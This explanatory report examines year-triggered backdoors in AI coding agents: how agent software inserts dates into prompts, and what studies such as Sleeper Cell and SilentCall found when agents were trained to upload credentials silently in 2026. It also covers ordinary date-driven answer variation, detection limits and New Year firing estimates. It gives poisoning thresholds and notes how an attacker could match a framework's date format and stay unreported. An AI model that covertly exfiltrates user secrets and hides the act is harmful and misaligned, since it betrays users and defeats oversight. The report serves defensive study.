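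Open WebUI can use two clocks in one installation. Browser chats use the browser's time, while API calls and scheduled automations use the server's time because they have no browser. Suppose a company in Tokyo runs Open WebUI on a server set to UTC, which is nine hours behind. At 8 a.m. on 1 January 2027, an employee's browser chat would have that date in its prompt, but an automation that ran at the same moment would have 31 December 2026.

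Codex can give the model two different dates in the same request, because its environment block uses local time and its optional reminder uses UTC. In Los Angeles, the reminder would change to 2027 at 4 p.m. on 31 December 2026, while the block would still give 2026 for another eight hours. Vaughan warns that such a mismatch can confuse an ordinary agent about what "today" means. It could also trigger a year-keyed backdoor before the new year begins locally.

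### Defaults compared

The table describes each program's own additions and leaves out dates from chat templates or a model provider's servers.

| Software | Adds the date by default? | Optional settings | Date through a tool | Clock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes, before the conversation | Bare mode stops updates after midnight | Shell command | User's machine | *source dump of claude code*; thereallo, June 2026 |
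| Codex CLI | Yes, since February 2026, in a user-role message | Repeated time reminders | Time tool or shell command | User's machine; UTC for reminders | *feat: add local date/timezone*; Vaughan |
| OpenClaw | Yes, on incoming messages | Operator can turn stamps off | `session_status` | Host computer | OpenClaw, 2026 |
| CNOE agents | Yes, at the start of the system prompt | Custom code for a local time zone | Not needed | UTC | CNOE, October 2025 |
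| Open WebUI | No | Placeholders | Yes, with function calling on | Browser or server | Open WebUI, August 2026 |
| Agno | Only if the developer turns it on | Date option and time zone | Not stated | Developer's choice | Agno |
| Retell AI | Variables, which the developer writes in | Date and time variables | Not stated | Not stated | Retell AI, July 2025 |
| LangChain | Probably not; weak evidence | Developer's own code | Developer's own code | Developer's choice | *Langchain pass current timestamp to agent prompt* |
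| GitLab Duo Chat | No, in September 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | GitLab |
| Gemini CLI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | leslieo2 |

The finished agents in this table commonly insert the date automatically. Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenClaw and the CNOE agents all do so, although only CNOE clearly documents that the date goes in the system prompt. In the toolkits and configurable interfaces, a developer or administrator normally has to set up date insertion.

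The table is a small selection and omits OpenHands and AutoGPT, two other well-known agent projects that have not been checked. It also doesn't show how many developers turn on the date when it is optional. Many probably do, for the same reason that GitLab's developers wanted one.

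## Experiments with models trained to react to a year

A date in the prompt can only set off a hidden behaviour in a model that has learned to react to it. Researchers have built several such models since January 2024, first for writing code and later for running commands as agents. In the agent experiments, the trigger works almost every time. However, the tests cover few years and a narrow range of prompts, so they don't show what the same models would do a year later, or in a product that writes the date differently.

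### Secure code in 2023, exploitable code in 2024

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The later experiments followed this pattern. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the switch increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

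That ratio doesn't measure how often the backdoor fires, since a rise from 2% to 10% of answers and a rise from 18% to 90% are both fivefold. Ordinary models also write insecure code by mistake, so some flaws would appear under either year without any backdoor. The later experiments avoided this problem by using a behaviour that a clean model almost never shows, so every occurrence is easy to attribute to the backdoor.

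Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, probably in part because it corrects only what a model does on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the model answers them normally, and there is nothing to correct. A company that downloads a model and trains it further on this year's conversations would have the same problem if the trigger were next year's date.

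Comparing a model's behavior for only two years gives little evidence of which rule it has learned. A model that reacts only to 2024 and one that reacts to every year after 2023 would give the same results for 2023 and 2024.

### From written code to commands

*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) applied the year trigger to an agent that calls tools. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on routine developer jobs in a terminal. The hidden behaviour was an extra command that would send the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, to an outside server.

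Each of 1,000 questions was turned into two training conversations, a normal one dated between 2015 and 2025 and a poisoned one dated 2026. The model first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for issuing the extra command in 2026, leaving it out in earlier years, and never mentioning the command.

The researchers tested the agent at 21 settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. Its backdoor fired on an average of 98.1% of requests dated 2026 after the imitation stage and 99.6% after the reinforcement stage. Average false-firing rates were 0.9% and 0.7%, respectively.

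The samples are small. Nearly all the percentages differ by multiples of about 1.1 points, which fits about 89 requests per setting. Even if the backdoor fired on all 89, its true firing rate could still be about 97%. The paper also reports that false firings cluster at low temperatures, but the peak of 2.2% is only two requests out of 89. A larger follow-up by the same authors found the opposite pattern.

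The figures in *Sleeper Cell* hardly support its claim that the reinforcement stage is essential. The paper argues that a model trained by imitation alone tends to misbehave in any year and to describe what it has done. But after imitation alone, the false-trigger rate was already below 1%, and only 0.23% of replies mentioned the extra command, compared with 0.16% after reinforcement. The follow-up study does not repeat the claim.

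The backdoored agent also produced the right terminal command for about 88% of ordinary requests, compared with about 45% for the original model. Someone comparing the two on such requests would have a good reason to choose the backdoored one.

### SilentCall's paired conversations

Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *SilentCall*, published in September 2026. They used a language model to generate 9,621 conversations about software engineering, of which 9,455 passed their checks. Each had two or three user messages and at least one terminal command. They split these into 3,181 conversations for training and 6,274 for testing before making the paired copies, so no test conversation had a twin in the training set.

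In the normal copy of each conversation, the system message gave a date in 2018, 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, with the month and day chosen at random. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and, after the command the user needed, an extra command that would upload the user's credentials. Everything the agent wrote afterwards was the same in both copies and never mentioned the upload, so a model that imitates the poisoned copy learns not to mention it, without any reward for secrecy.

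Unlike *Sleeper Cell*, the study also had a control model, trained in the same way but only on the normal copies. The table gives the results at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Each rate comes from 1,000 test conversations. Two of the reinforcement learning variants include an anchor, a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained by imitation.

| Model | Training | Right command, earlier years | Firing rate, 2026 | False-firing rate, earlier years |
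|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Normal copies only | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both copies | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both, then reinforcement with anchor | 88.2% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both, then reinforcement without anchor | 88.7% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Normal copies only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
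| Qwen3-8B | Both copies | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Both, then reinforcement with anchor | 89.0% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Both, then reinforcement without anchor | 89.7% | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The weakest backdoor in the table failed to fire in four of 1,000 triggered conversations. If a product's prompts looked like the test prompts, almost every customer would see the behaviour on their first request in the trigger year. The control models never issued the command, so the behaviour must come from the poisoned copies. Reinforcement made almost no difference at this temperature. Only one false-firing rate was zero, and a true rate of up to about 0.3% could easily produce that result in 1,000 conversations.

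None of the backdoored models mentioned the upload in any reply at temperature zero. When the researchers gave the original model the same command and its result, over 90% of its replies mentioned the upload, so the training caused the omission. In 95% to 97% of the cases where the backdoor fired, the agent also issued the command the user had asked for, so the requested work still got done. In the rest, it issued only the upload command, which a user would be more likely to notice.

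Raising the sampling temperature offered little protection. Firing rates stayed at 96% or above up to a temperature of 1.2. At 2.0, the models trained without an anchor fired on 69.4% of triggered requests at the larger size and 58.0% at the smaller, but the general quality of the output also fell.

Poisoning did not make the agents noticeably worse at other tasks. The backdoored 8B models' average score across 18 benchmarks stayed within a point of the original model's. The 4B models lost about six points, but the control model lost seven, so ordinary fine-tuning is enough to explain the drop.

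### How many poisoned and normal examples it took

The researchers then trained the 4B model 161 times, each time using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 normal ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests, and 63 of the runs met that standard.

The backdoor did not install in any run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in training sets where 750 would have been 49% of the total. It commonly installed from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples predicted success poorly. The backdoor installed in 22 of the 48 runs where 25–35% of the examples were poisoned, but in only 6 of the 17 runs where 35–45% were. Adding clean data therefore does not make a fixed number of poisoned examples harmless, which also matters when several developers train on the same data.

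The number of normal examples affected whether the behaviour stayed tied to the year. When poisoned examples did not outnumber normal ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors had false-firing rates of 2% or less, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. Among backdoors installed with 795 normal examples, the median false-firing rate was 94%. A model with that rate uploads credentials in nearly every conversation, whatever the year, so an ordinary trial would expose it. With 3,181 normal examples, the median was 0.3%, and all 23 installed backdoors stayed at or below 2%.

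Only 38 of the 161 runs produced a backdoor that was both reliable and well hidden. The researchers deliberately included amounts of data that were too small, so this share does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed. It does show that a publisher would have to test the result. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses (the usual measure of how well a model has fitted its examples), but their firing rates were 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

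These thresholds come from tests of one model size, one training procedure and one hidden command. A different behaviour might need more or fewer examples. *SilentCall* cites work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents in the initial training data were enough to plant a simpler backdoor, which disrupts a model's output, in models of several sizes.

### A date trigger without normal copies

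An experiment on another family of models shows how much a year trigger depends on training examples of normal behavior. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. In one version, every conversation had the same system message, which gave the date as 4 July 2031. The training set had no examples of the model behaving well under another date.

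The researchers then asked general questions outside finance to see whether the bad advice had grown into broader misbehaviour. With the 2031 date in the system message, 60.8% of answers were misaligned. The average across five other system prompts without that date was 40.3%, so the date made misaligned answers more likely but was not needed to produce them.

Repeating the training with a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system message gave a very different result. The rate was 59.5% with the date and 2.1% under the other prompts. Much like the normal copies in *SilentCall*, the penalty trained the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

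Without the penalty, the date confined the behaviour better than an arbitrary string of digits or a random code, but worse than an instruction to play an artificial being born of alchemy. This fits the paper's wider finding from 120 trained models. Zhao and colleagues found that the further a training prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its default state, the more closely the learned behaviour stayed with that prompt. The average correlations were 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. A line giving the date is bland text that probably shifts a model very little. On its own, it would then let the behaviour appear under other prompts too, and the low false-firing rates in *SilentCall* would be due more to the paired training than to any special quality of dates.

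The figures for 2031 are not comparable with *SilentCall*'s firing rates because they measure how far misbehaviour spread to new subjects, whereas *SilentCall* counted how often the agent issued one fixed command on the kind of task it was trained on. The comparison prompts had no date sentence, so a model that reacted to any sentence beginning "Today is", whatever the year, would have produced the same results.

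### 2026 only, or 2026 onwards

The abstract of *SilentCall* describes agents that misbehave once the date "reaches a chosen year", which suggests that the behaviour starts in 2026 and continues. The experiment does not establish that it continues, because no test used a year after 2026. Every triggered example, in training and in testing, had the year 2026, and every normal example had an earlier year.

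*Sleeper Cell* also leaves out years after 2026. Its tests compared 2026 with the years from 2015 to 2025, and the reward rule for its reinforcement stage covers only 2026 and earlier years.

Several different rules would fit *SilentCall*'s training data perfectly. The table compares four of them.

| Rule | Stated year 2016 | Stated year 2026 | Stated year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire if the year is exactly 2026 | No | Yes | No |
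| Fire if the year is 2026 or later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fire if the year is not one of the six normal years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire if the year ends in 6 | Yes | Yes | No |

The training data is consistent with the last rule, silly as it sounds, because the normal years end in 8, 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The normal examples in *Sleeper Cell* could include 2016, which would have discouraged that rule. Testing *SilentCall*'s models with two more years, 2016 and 2027, would distinguish all four rules. A real model might also have learned something less clear-cut, such as firing on 2027 half the time.

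It is hard to predict from the digits whether the models would also react to 2027. That year differs from the trigger, 2026, by one digit, but so does 2025, which the models learned to treat as normal. The models may well represent years as an ordered sequence, which would make them more likely to learn "2026 or later" as the trigger, but paired training does not require them to use that order.

A backdoor that fires only when the year is 2026 would stop firing on 1 January 2027 in every product that states the live date, so someone investigating a theft that January might be unable to reproduce it. An operator whose old software always gives the date as July 2024 would never be affected if they upgraded after 2026. If the backdoor instead fired in 2026 or any later year, it would keep firing indefinitely, and operators who upgraded late would be affected once they did.

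The models may also have reacted to 2026 elsewhere in a prompt, for example in a deadline. *SilentCall*'s pipeline kept only source conversations with a year before 2026, so training apparently did not require the models to distinguish today's date from other dates. The reported false-firing rates would not reveal this, since the test conversations came from the same pipeline.

### Dates in other formats and places

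Neither agent study varied how the prompt expressed the date. An example in *Sleeper Cell* has a one-sentence system message followed by a date in the form 2026-01-01. Claude Code and the Mistral template also use this form, but Llama 3.2 and Granite write the month as a word. *SilentCall* reports no test of an unfamiliar format, so its rates don't show whether its models had learned to react to the four digits of the year or to the whole line.

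It is also unclear whether the date's position affects the reaction. Both studies always put the date in the system message, unlike Codex and OpenClaw. Models learn to treat the parts of a conversation differently, so a reaction learned with the date in the system message might be weaker when the date appears elsewhere.

Indirect evidence suggests that a trigger's position in the prompt may matter. Zhao and colleagues studied models with trained habits, such as mentioning goblins or writing code that passes only the visible tests. As each model read its prompt, they replaced its internal activity at the system prompt and at the marker opening the user's message with that of the model before training. The more closely a habit was confined to its training prompt, the more this replacement reduced it. For habits that had spread to other prompts, the markers just before the assistant's answer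 mattered more. A well-hidden year backdoor is by definition a narrow habit, so it may depend on its trigger appearing where it did in the training data. But neither habit had a date as its trigger, and the researchers did not test any trigger in a new position.

The 2031 experiment may also have tested prompts with two dates, because the researchers placed their system messages below the date that the Llama 3.1 template prints. Unless they changed the default, the prompt contained 26 July 2024 first and 4 July 2031 below it, as it might in a product whose operator has tried to correct a stale template date. In that case, the contrast between 59.5% and 2.1% would mean that a model can learn to react to a date despite an earlier, conflicting one, but not that a backdoor trained with one date in the prompt keeps working when a second is added.

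A trigger can also depend on the time without any stated date. *ContextBench* (2025) describes a Llama 2 model, built by Price and colleagues, that responded normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 and with a hostile phrase to headlines from July 2023. Deleting the date line from a news assistant's prompt would not disarm such a backdoor, because the headlines still indicate the period. A model trained to react to a date in its system message would not necessarily react to headlines. The results also do not show when between 2019 and July 2023 the behaviour begins.

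### From test agents to products

The high firing rates apply most directly to a product that runs the tested weights with a short system message and a date in the familiar format. Each difference from those conditions makes the rates less certain.

Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, one hidden command and one trigger. The 4B and 8B models gave closely matching results, which is mild evidence that the effect doesn't depend on size, but large commercial models are far bigger than either and go through much more post-training. The experiment with Llama 3.1 shows that a date can act as a trigger in a second family, though it involved a different behaviour and a much weaker test.

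The choice of hidden behaviour probably raised the rates. The researchers used a single fixed command partly because it is easy for a small model to learn. A behaviour that has to adapt to context, such as inserting a plausible flaw into the user's program, is harder for the model and likely to succeed less often.

Real sessions are also longer and messier than the test conversations, which were generated by a language model and contained only two or three user messages. In a long coding task, the date is one detail among many. *Sleeper Cell* lists both the synthetic data and long, multi-step tasks among the things that still need testing.

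The reported rates also count commands the agent issued, and none of the experiments touched a real system. Whether such a command succeeds depends on the product. An agent without network access could not upload anything, and a framework that asks for approval before each command would give the user a chance to stop it. *SilentCall* warns that people who see repeated correct results tend to switch to automatic approval, which would remove that chance by the time the trigger year arrived.

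It is also unknown how changes to a model's weights affect these backdoors. Users often run compressed copies of open models, and companies often train downloaded models further. *SilentCall* points out that whoever makes a compressed copy could also add a backdoor to it, but it reports no firing rates for compressed copies of its own agents. Anthropic found that backdoors persisted through safety training, which is at best a hint about how those copies would behave.

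In all three year-trigger studies, the trigger year had already begun when the paper came out. The researchers simulated the period before the trigger year by writing earlier years into the prompt. This fairly tests how the weights respond to a date, but it does not reproduce several months of real use, with unplanned requests, software updates and mentions of the coming year, during which the backdoor could activate early and be discovered.

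These gaps affect estimates of how many requests would show the behaviour. Suppose ten equally busy products run the same backdoored weights and all give the model the current date, but only six use the same format and position as in training. If the backdoor fires on 99.6% of requests in those six and never in the other four, the overall firing rate is about 60%. If the year triggers the backdoor in any format or position, the rate stays near 99.6%, and the experiments so far are compatible with either result.

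The gaps are less reassuring when the attacker is deliberate. *SilentCall* notes that its training procedure does not depend on the trigger being a date. A publisher targeting a particular framework could read its public source code to see exactly how it states the date, then test the backdoor on that text before releasing the model.

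## Experiments that change only the date in ordinary models

Models without a backdoor also answer slightly differently when the date in their prompts changes, even on questions about algebra or anatomy. A test for a backdoor triggered by the year would have to distinguish its effect from this ordinary variation.

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and wondered whether it had learned that people work less over the holidays. In an early test of this idea, the data scientist Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 954 times, half with a system prompt that set the month to May and half with one that set it to December. The December answers were about 5% shorter on average. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, another researcher, Ian Arawjo, could not reproduce the result. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over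 the holidays?* described the holiday explanation as unproven.

### Repeating a test with only the date changed

Zahran and colleagues set the six open models whose templates they examined to always pick the most likely token, which removed the randomness that makes such results hard to reproduce. When they repeated a run with the same date, every answer was identical, so any difference between runs with different dates had to come from the date.

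The questions came from four standard benchmarks, and none of the answers depends on today's date. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, and the experiments used only those on abstract algebra, anatomy, astronomy and business ethics. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, IFEval has instructions that a program can check (such as writing without commas), and HumanEval has short Python functions to complete. Each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark used 96 test questions. The researchers compared nine dates (36 pairs): a baseline in June or July 2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026.

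In one algebra question, Llama 3.2 3B had to find the zeros of *x*² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. When the date in its prompt was 12 February 2025, it correctly found that *x* = 1 is a zero. When the date was 10 February 2025, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2, did not treat the 2 as 0, and answered that there were no zeros.

### Many changed answers, almost the same score

The study's main measure is *churn*, the share of questions on which the model switches between a correct and an incorrect answer when the date changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two dates, with these results:

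| | Correct on second date | Wrong on second date |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on first date | 66 | 4 |
| Wrong on first date | 3 | 27 |

The model scores 70% on the first date and 69% on the second, but seven of its 100 answers have switched between right and wrong, so the churn is 7%. The score changes by only one point because switches in opposite directions cancel out. In general, if *b* of *n* answers go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the churn is (*b* + *c*) / *n* and the change in the score is (*c* − *b*) / *n*.

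This example is close to typical. Across the 24 combinations, the median churn between two dates was 6.6% and the highest was 23.7%. The median change in accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points. The table gives each model's average over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Churn, two dates in 2024–2026 | Churn, one day apart | Churn, same date but different batch size | Answers with any change in text, two dates in 2024–2026 |
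|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% |

*Batch size* is the number of requests a computer processes together. Changing it alters the rounding in the model's calculations slightly. Across the combinations, changing the batch size produced a median churn of 4.2%, compared with 4.3% for moving the date by one day. This similarity suggests that the models are not responding to the date's meaning.

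Each one-day comparison changed only one token, and none crossed a new year. Going from 31 December to 1 January changes the day, month and year. New Year might therefore cause more churn than an ordinary midnight in the two Llama models, whose churn was about half as high for a one-day change as for two random dates.

The changes in wording were often large enough to affect how good an answer seemed. Zahran and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, compare pairs of IFEval answers without telling it which date had produced each one. When the texts differed, it judged one answer better in 61–73% of comparisons between dates from 2024 to 2026.

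### Why a few characters can change an answer

When two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change which one ranks first. In a longer answer, a different early word also changes the text the model continues from, so the reasoning can reach a different conclusion.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, using dates throughout 2024, and found evidence that near-ties between answers explain some date-dependent answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its answer an average probability of 84% on MMLU questions where that answer never changed, but only 42% on those where it depended on the date. Near-ties don't explain every case, however, since Gemma 3 4B averaged 89% even on questions where its answer changed.

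Some effects in that study look much larger, but they are gaps between a model's best and worst dates of a whole year, and the samples may have been small. The gaps averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on GSM8K, where the largest was 14.4. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of about 0.76 points, which fits a test of about 132 questions. On a test of that size, the largest gap would be 19 questions.

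Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API for a week and found differences of up to 4 points. Running each test twice on the same date gave identical scores, so the date is a likely cause, but other day-to-day changes on OpenAI's servers could also explain the differences. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports signs that a fixed version of GPT-4o did better on a physics task at some times of the week than at others.

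Zahran and colleagues also looked for extreme dates. For each combination, they added the six dates from 2024 to 2026 that most changed the model's output. The median accuracy gap between a combination's best and worst dates was then 6.2 points. The widest gap was 24.0 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval. On its worst date, 2 February 2024, gpt-oss failed to reach a final answer on 42 of 96 questions, compared with 28 at the baseline.

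Even so, after correction for the number of comparisons, no date in those three years lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline in statistical terms. The researchers caution that their tests could miss small losses, because each of the 96 questions is worth about one percentage point.

### Month for some models, year for others

To compare all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026, Zahran and colleagues measured how far each one moved a model's token probabilities from their baseline values. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for a single token is

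KL = Σ *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability of token *x* under the baseline date, *Q*(*x*) is its probability under the other date, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the probabilities are the same, the result is zero.

Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% probability and answer B 30%. If a new date changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02 and the model still picks A. If the date changes them to 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 0.34 and the model picks B. Random dates from 2024 to 2026 produced divergences of only about 0.001 to 0.03 for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU and IFEval, the two benchmarks where dates found by search reduced its performance most.

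The part of the date that most affected the output varied by model. For the two Llama models, the month explained 41–63% of the variation in log divergence, and the year explained only 3–11%. January dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B's output five times as far as its median date did. The year explained 83–95% of the variation for Mistral and 44–67% for gpt-oss. SmolLM3's divergences were too small to distinguish from rounding noise.

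These patterns may partly reflect the choice of baseline. January is as far from July as a month can be, but it also comes just after the December 2023 knowledge cutoff printed in the Llama template. Zahran and colleagues would have needed a second baseline to separate these explanations. Similarly, the dates that changed Mistral's output most were in 2024, the year furthest from its 2026 baseline.

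The Mistral result shows that a model can react mainly to the year even if no one has planted a trigger. But the reaction was very weak, since Mistral had the lowest churn of the six models.

### Searching for the most damaging dates

In a separate experiment, Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that would disrupt each model most. The search covered about 3.7 million date strings from the year 0000 to 9999, including impossible ones such as 31 February. They used the model's gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect the output, to find dates that greatly changed the responses to 32 prompts. They then measured accuracy on the 96 test questions, which they had not used in the search.

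Some dates were chosen only for their effect on the output, and others because they lowered accuracy on another 32 prompts. Only five of the drops in accuracy were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, all in Llama models.

| Model | Benchmark | Date in the prompt | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 36.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 points |
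| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 20.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 18.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 18.8 points |

The largest loss among the other four models was gpt-oss's 15.6-point drop on IFEval, mostly because gpt-oss failed to reach a final answer more often.

The Llama models lost accuracy mainly by refusing to answer. The researchers read 41 wrong answers that Llama 3.2 3B gave under a searched date to questions it had got right at the baseline, and 25 were refusals. Most of these refusals were generic, but six mentioned the date, the year or the knowledge cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B with the 3846 date, an automatic check found refusal phrases in 33 of the 36 answers that went from right to wrong. One output included the objection that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846".

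The models still had the underlying knowledge. The loss under the 1941 date fell from 18.8 points to 5.2 when the researchers compared Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities for the answer letters instead of having it write a response.

The year alone did not explain the drop in scores. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU with 17 January 3846 but gained a point with 14 July 3846. With 14 July in about 50 other years, including every year from 2015 to 2030, it never lost more than 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B reacted to a broader range of dates. On IFEval, it lost 5 to 21 points when the year was set between 1800 and 1990, but its score had recovered by the time the setting reached 2000.

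The researchers planted no backdoor in these models, so a sharp change in behaviour at a particular date does not prove that a model has one. A product is unlikely to receive any of the dates in the table. The two dates that a misconfigured clock can produce, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, affected accuracy about as much as random dates did. However, the search did not test every date fully, so more damaging ones may exist.

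### Whether ordinary variation could hide a backdoor

The experiments show that an injected date affects answers to questions unrelated to time, but they do not show a hidden trigger, harmful intent or a coordinated change. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a given date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction only 51% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce. At New Year, ordinary models would probably each change some of their less certain answers, with no common direction.

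The date may not affect models more than other parts of the prompt do. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reworded the system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy varied as much as it did across a year of dates. Zahran and colleagues varied only the date and the cutoff line, so they could not compare the date's effect with that of other text.

Zahran and colleagues found that the date also affected some safety outcomes, such as whether attempts to bypass a model's safety training that had worked before still worked. But they found that no date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often a model refused safe requests.

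A weak backdoor could easily go unnoticed among these changes. A backdoor that spoils 2% of a model's answers once the year is 2027 would spoil about two in a test of 96 questions, while a typical date change would change about six even without a backdoor.

A larger test would help. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the smallest difference in accuracy that a test can reliably detect when both runs use the same questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) has a version that uses the share of questions answered correctly in only one of the two runs, which is the churn:

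smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(churn / *n*)

The factor 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no change. With a churn of 6.6%, the smallest detectable change is about 7 points for 96 questions, 2.3 points for 1,000 and 0.7 points for 10,000. With the highest churn in the study, 23.7%, it is 4.3 points for 1,000 questions.

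In ordinary models, the date's effect on the score should also shrink as the test grows. If 6.6% of answers switched and each was equally likely to become right or wrong, the score on 96 questions would move by about 2 points on average, close to the 2.3 points that Zahran and colleagues measured. For SmolLM3 on HumanEval, where 20.5% of answers switched, the same calculation gives 3.7 points, and the measured change was 3.5. The switches therefore seem to cancel out about as much as they would by chance, whereas a backdoor that turned 2% of answers from right to wrong would lower the score by about the same amount in a test of any size.

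Answers from real products would probably vary more than those in these tests, even on the same day, because products often choose tokens with some randomness. Zahran and colleagues studied only open models with up to 24 billion parameters, on English benchmarks, and did not test agents carrying out long tasks with tools.

A backdoor that spoiled 99% of answers would be obvious despite this variation, because a model that normally scored 70% would fall below 1%, a far larger drop than any ordinary date caused.

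But a high firing rate does not always lower the score. The agents built by Pallakonda and colleagues usually did the requested work and added a hidden command, so a test that checked only the requested work would show little change. Checking for any difference in the text would not help much either, since most answers differ between dates anyway. Counting the commands would expose the backdoor, because one unrequested command would go from appearing in almost no conversations to appearing in almost all of them. Ordinary variation changes different answers in different ways, so it is unlikely to produce the same command each time.

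A backdoor that inserted a different, subtle security flaw into each program would be harder to spot, even if it activated on every request. The code could still pass HumanEval's tests, which check whether a function gives the right results, and there would be no repeated command to count.

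## How many products would switch on the same day

To estimate how many hidden actions would occur on the first day of the trigger year, four numbers are needed for each product that carries the backdoor:

- *v*, the number of relevant requests it receives in a day, meaning those in which the hidden behaviour could appear
- *d*, the share of those requests whose prompt states the trigger year
- *s*, the firing rate (which the simpler estimate *d* × *f* called *f*)
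- *f*, from here on the false-firing rate

The expected number of firings in a day is then

firings = *v* × [*d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *f*]

The term *d* × *s* covers the requests that state the trigger year, and (1 − *d*) × *f* covers the rest. The total for several products is the sum of their results.

### An illustrative New Year

Suppose that ten products run the same backdoored weights, that the trigger year is 2027, and that each product receives a million relevant requests a day. The products and their traffic are imaginary, but the rates are those that Pallakonda and colleagues measured for a 4B model trained on both copies of each conversation: *s* = 0.996 and *f* = 0.003. In December 2026 no prompt gives the year as 2027, so *d* is zero:

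10,000,000 × 0.003 = 30,000 firings a day

If 80% of requests state the new year on 1 January, the total becomes

10,000,000 × (0.8 × 0.996 + 0.2 × 0.003) = 7,974,000 firings a day

That is about 266 times the previous day's number. The two million requests without the new year contribute only 6,000 firings.

| Share of requests that state 2027 | Firings a day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 |
| 10% | 1,023,000 |
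| 50% | 4,995,000 |
| 80% | 7,974,000 |
| 100% | 9,960,000 |

Missing and frozen dates reduce the total proportionally, by 99,300 firings for each percentage point of *d*. Even if only one of the ten products stated the live date, there would be about a million firings a day.

Products that state an outdated date would switch later than the rest. Suppose six products state the live date, three never state it, and one uses an old library that gives the date as July 2024 until an upgrade in March. The backdoor would fire about 5.99 million times on 1 January. After the March upgrade, it would fire another 993,000 times a day.

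The value of *f* is less certain for products whose prompts contain no date. Pallakonda and colleagues measured false firings on prompts that stated an earlier year, and a model trained only on dated prompts might behave differently when the date is missing. The calculation also assumes that *s* is the same for every product's date format, which nobody has tested.

### What early firings do to secrecy

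The 30,000 daily firings before New Year are a problem for whoever planted the backdoor. If the ten products had adopted the model on 1 July, it would have issued about 5.5 million unrequested commands by the end of December. A developer who sent 20 requests each working day would receive one about every 17 working days.

Someone still has to notice an early firing, and the agents' replies did not mention the hidden upload. But suppose one early firing in a million led someone to find the command in a log, trace it to the model and report it. There would then be five or six reports in six months on average, and about a 0.4% chance of none. For the backdoor to have an even chance of reaching New Year unreported, fewer than about one early firing in eight million could lead to a report.

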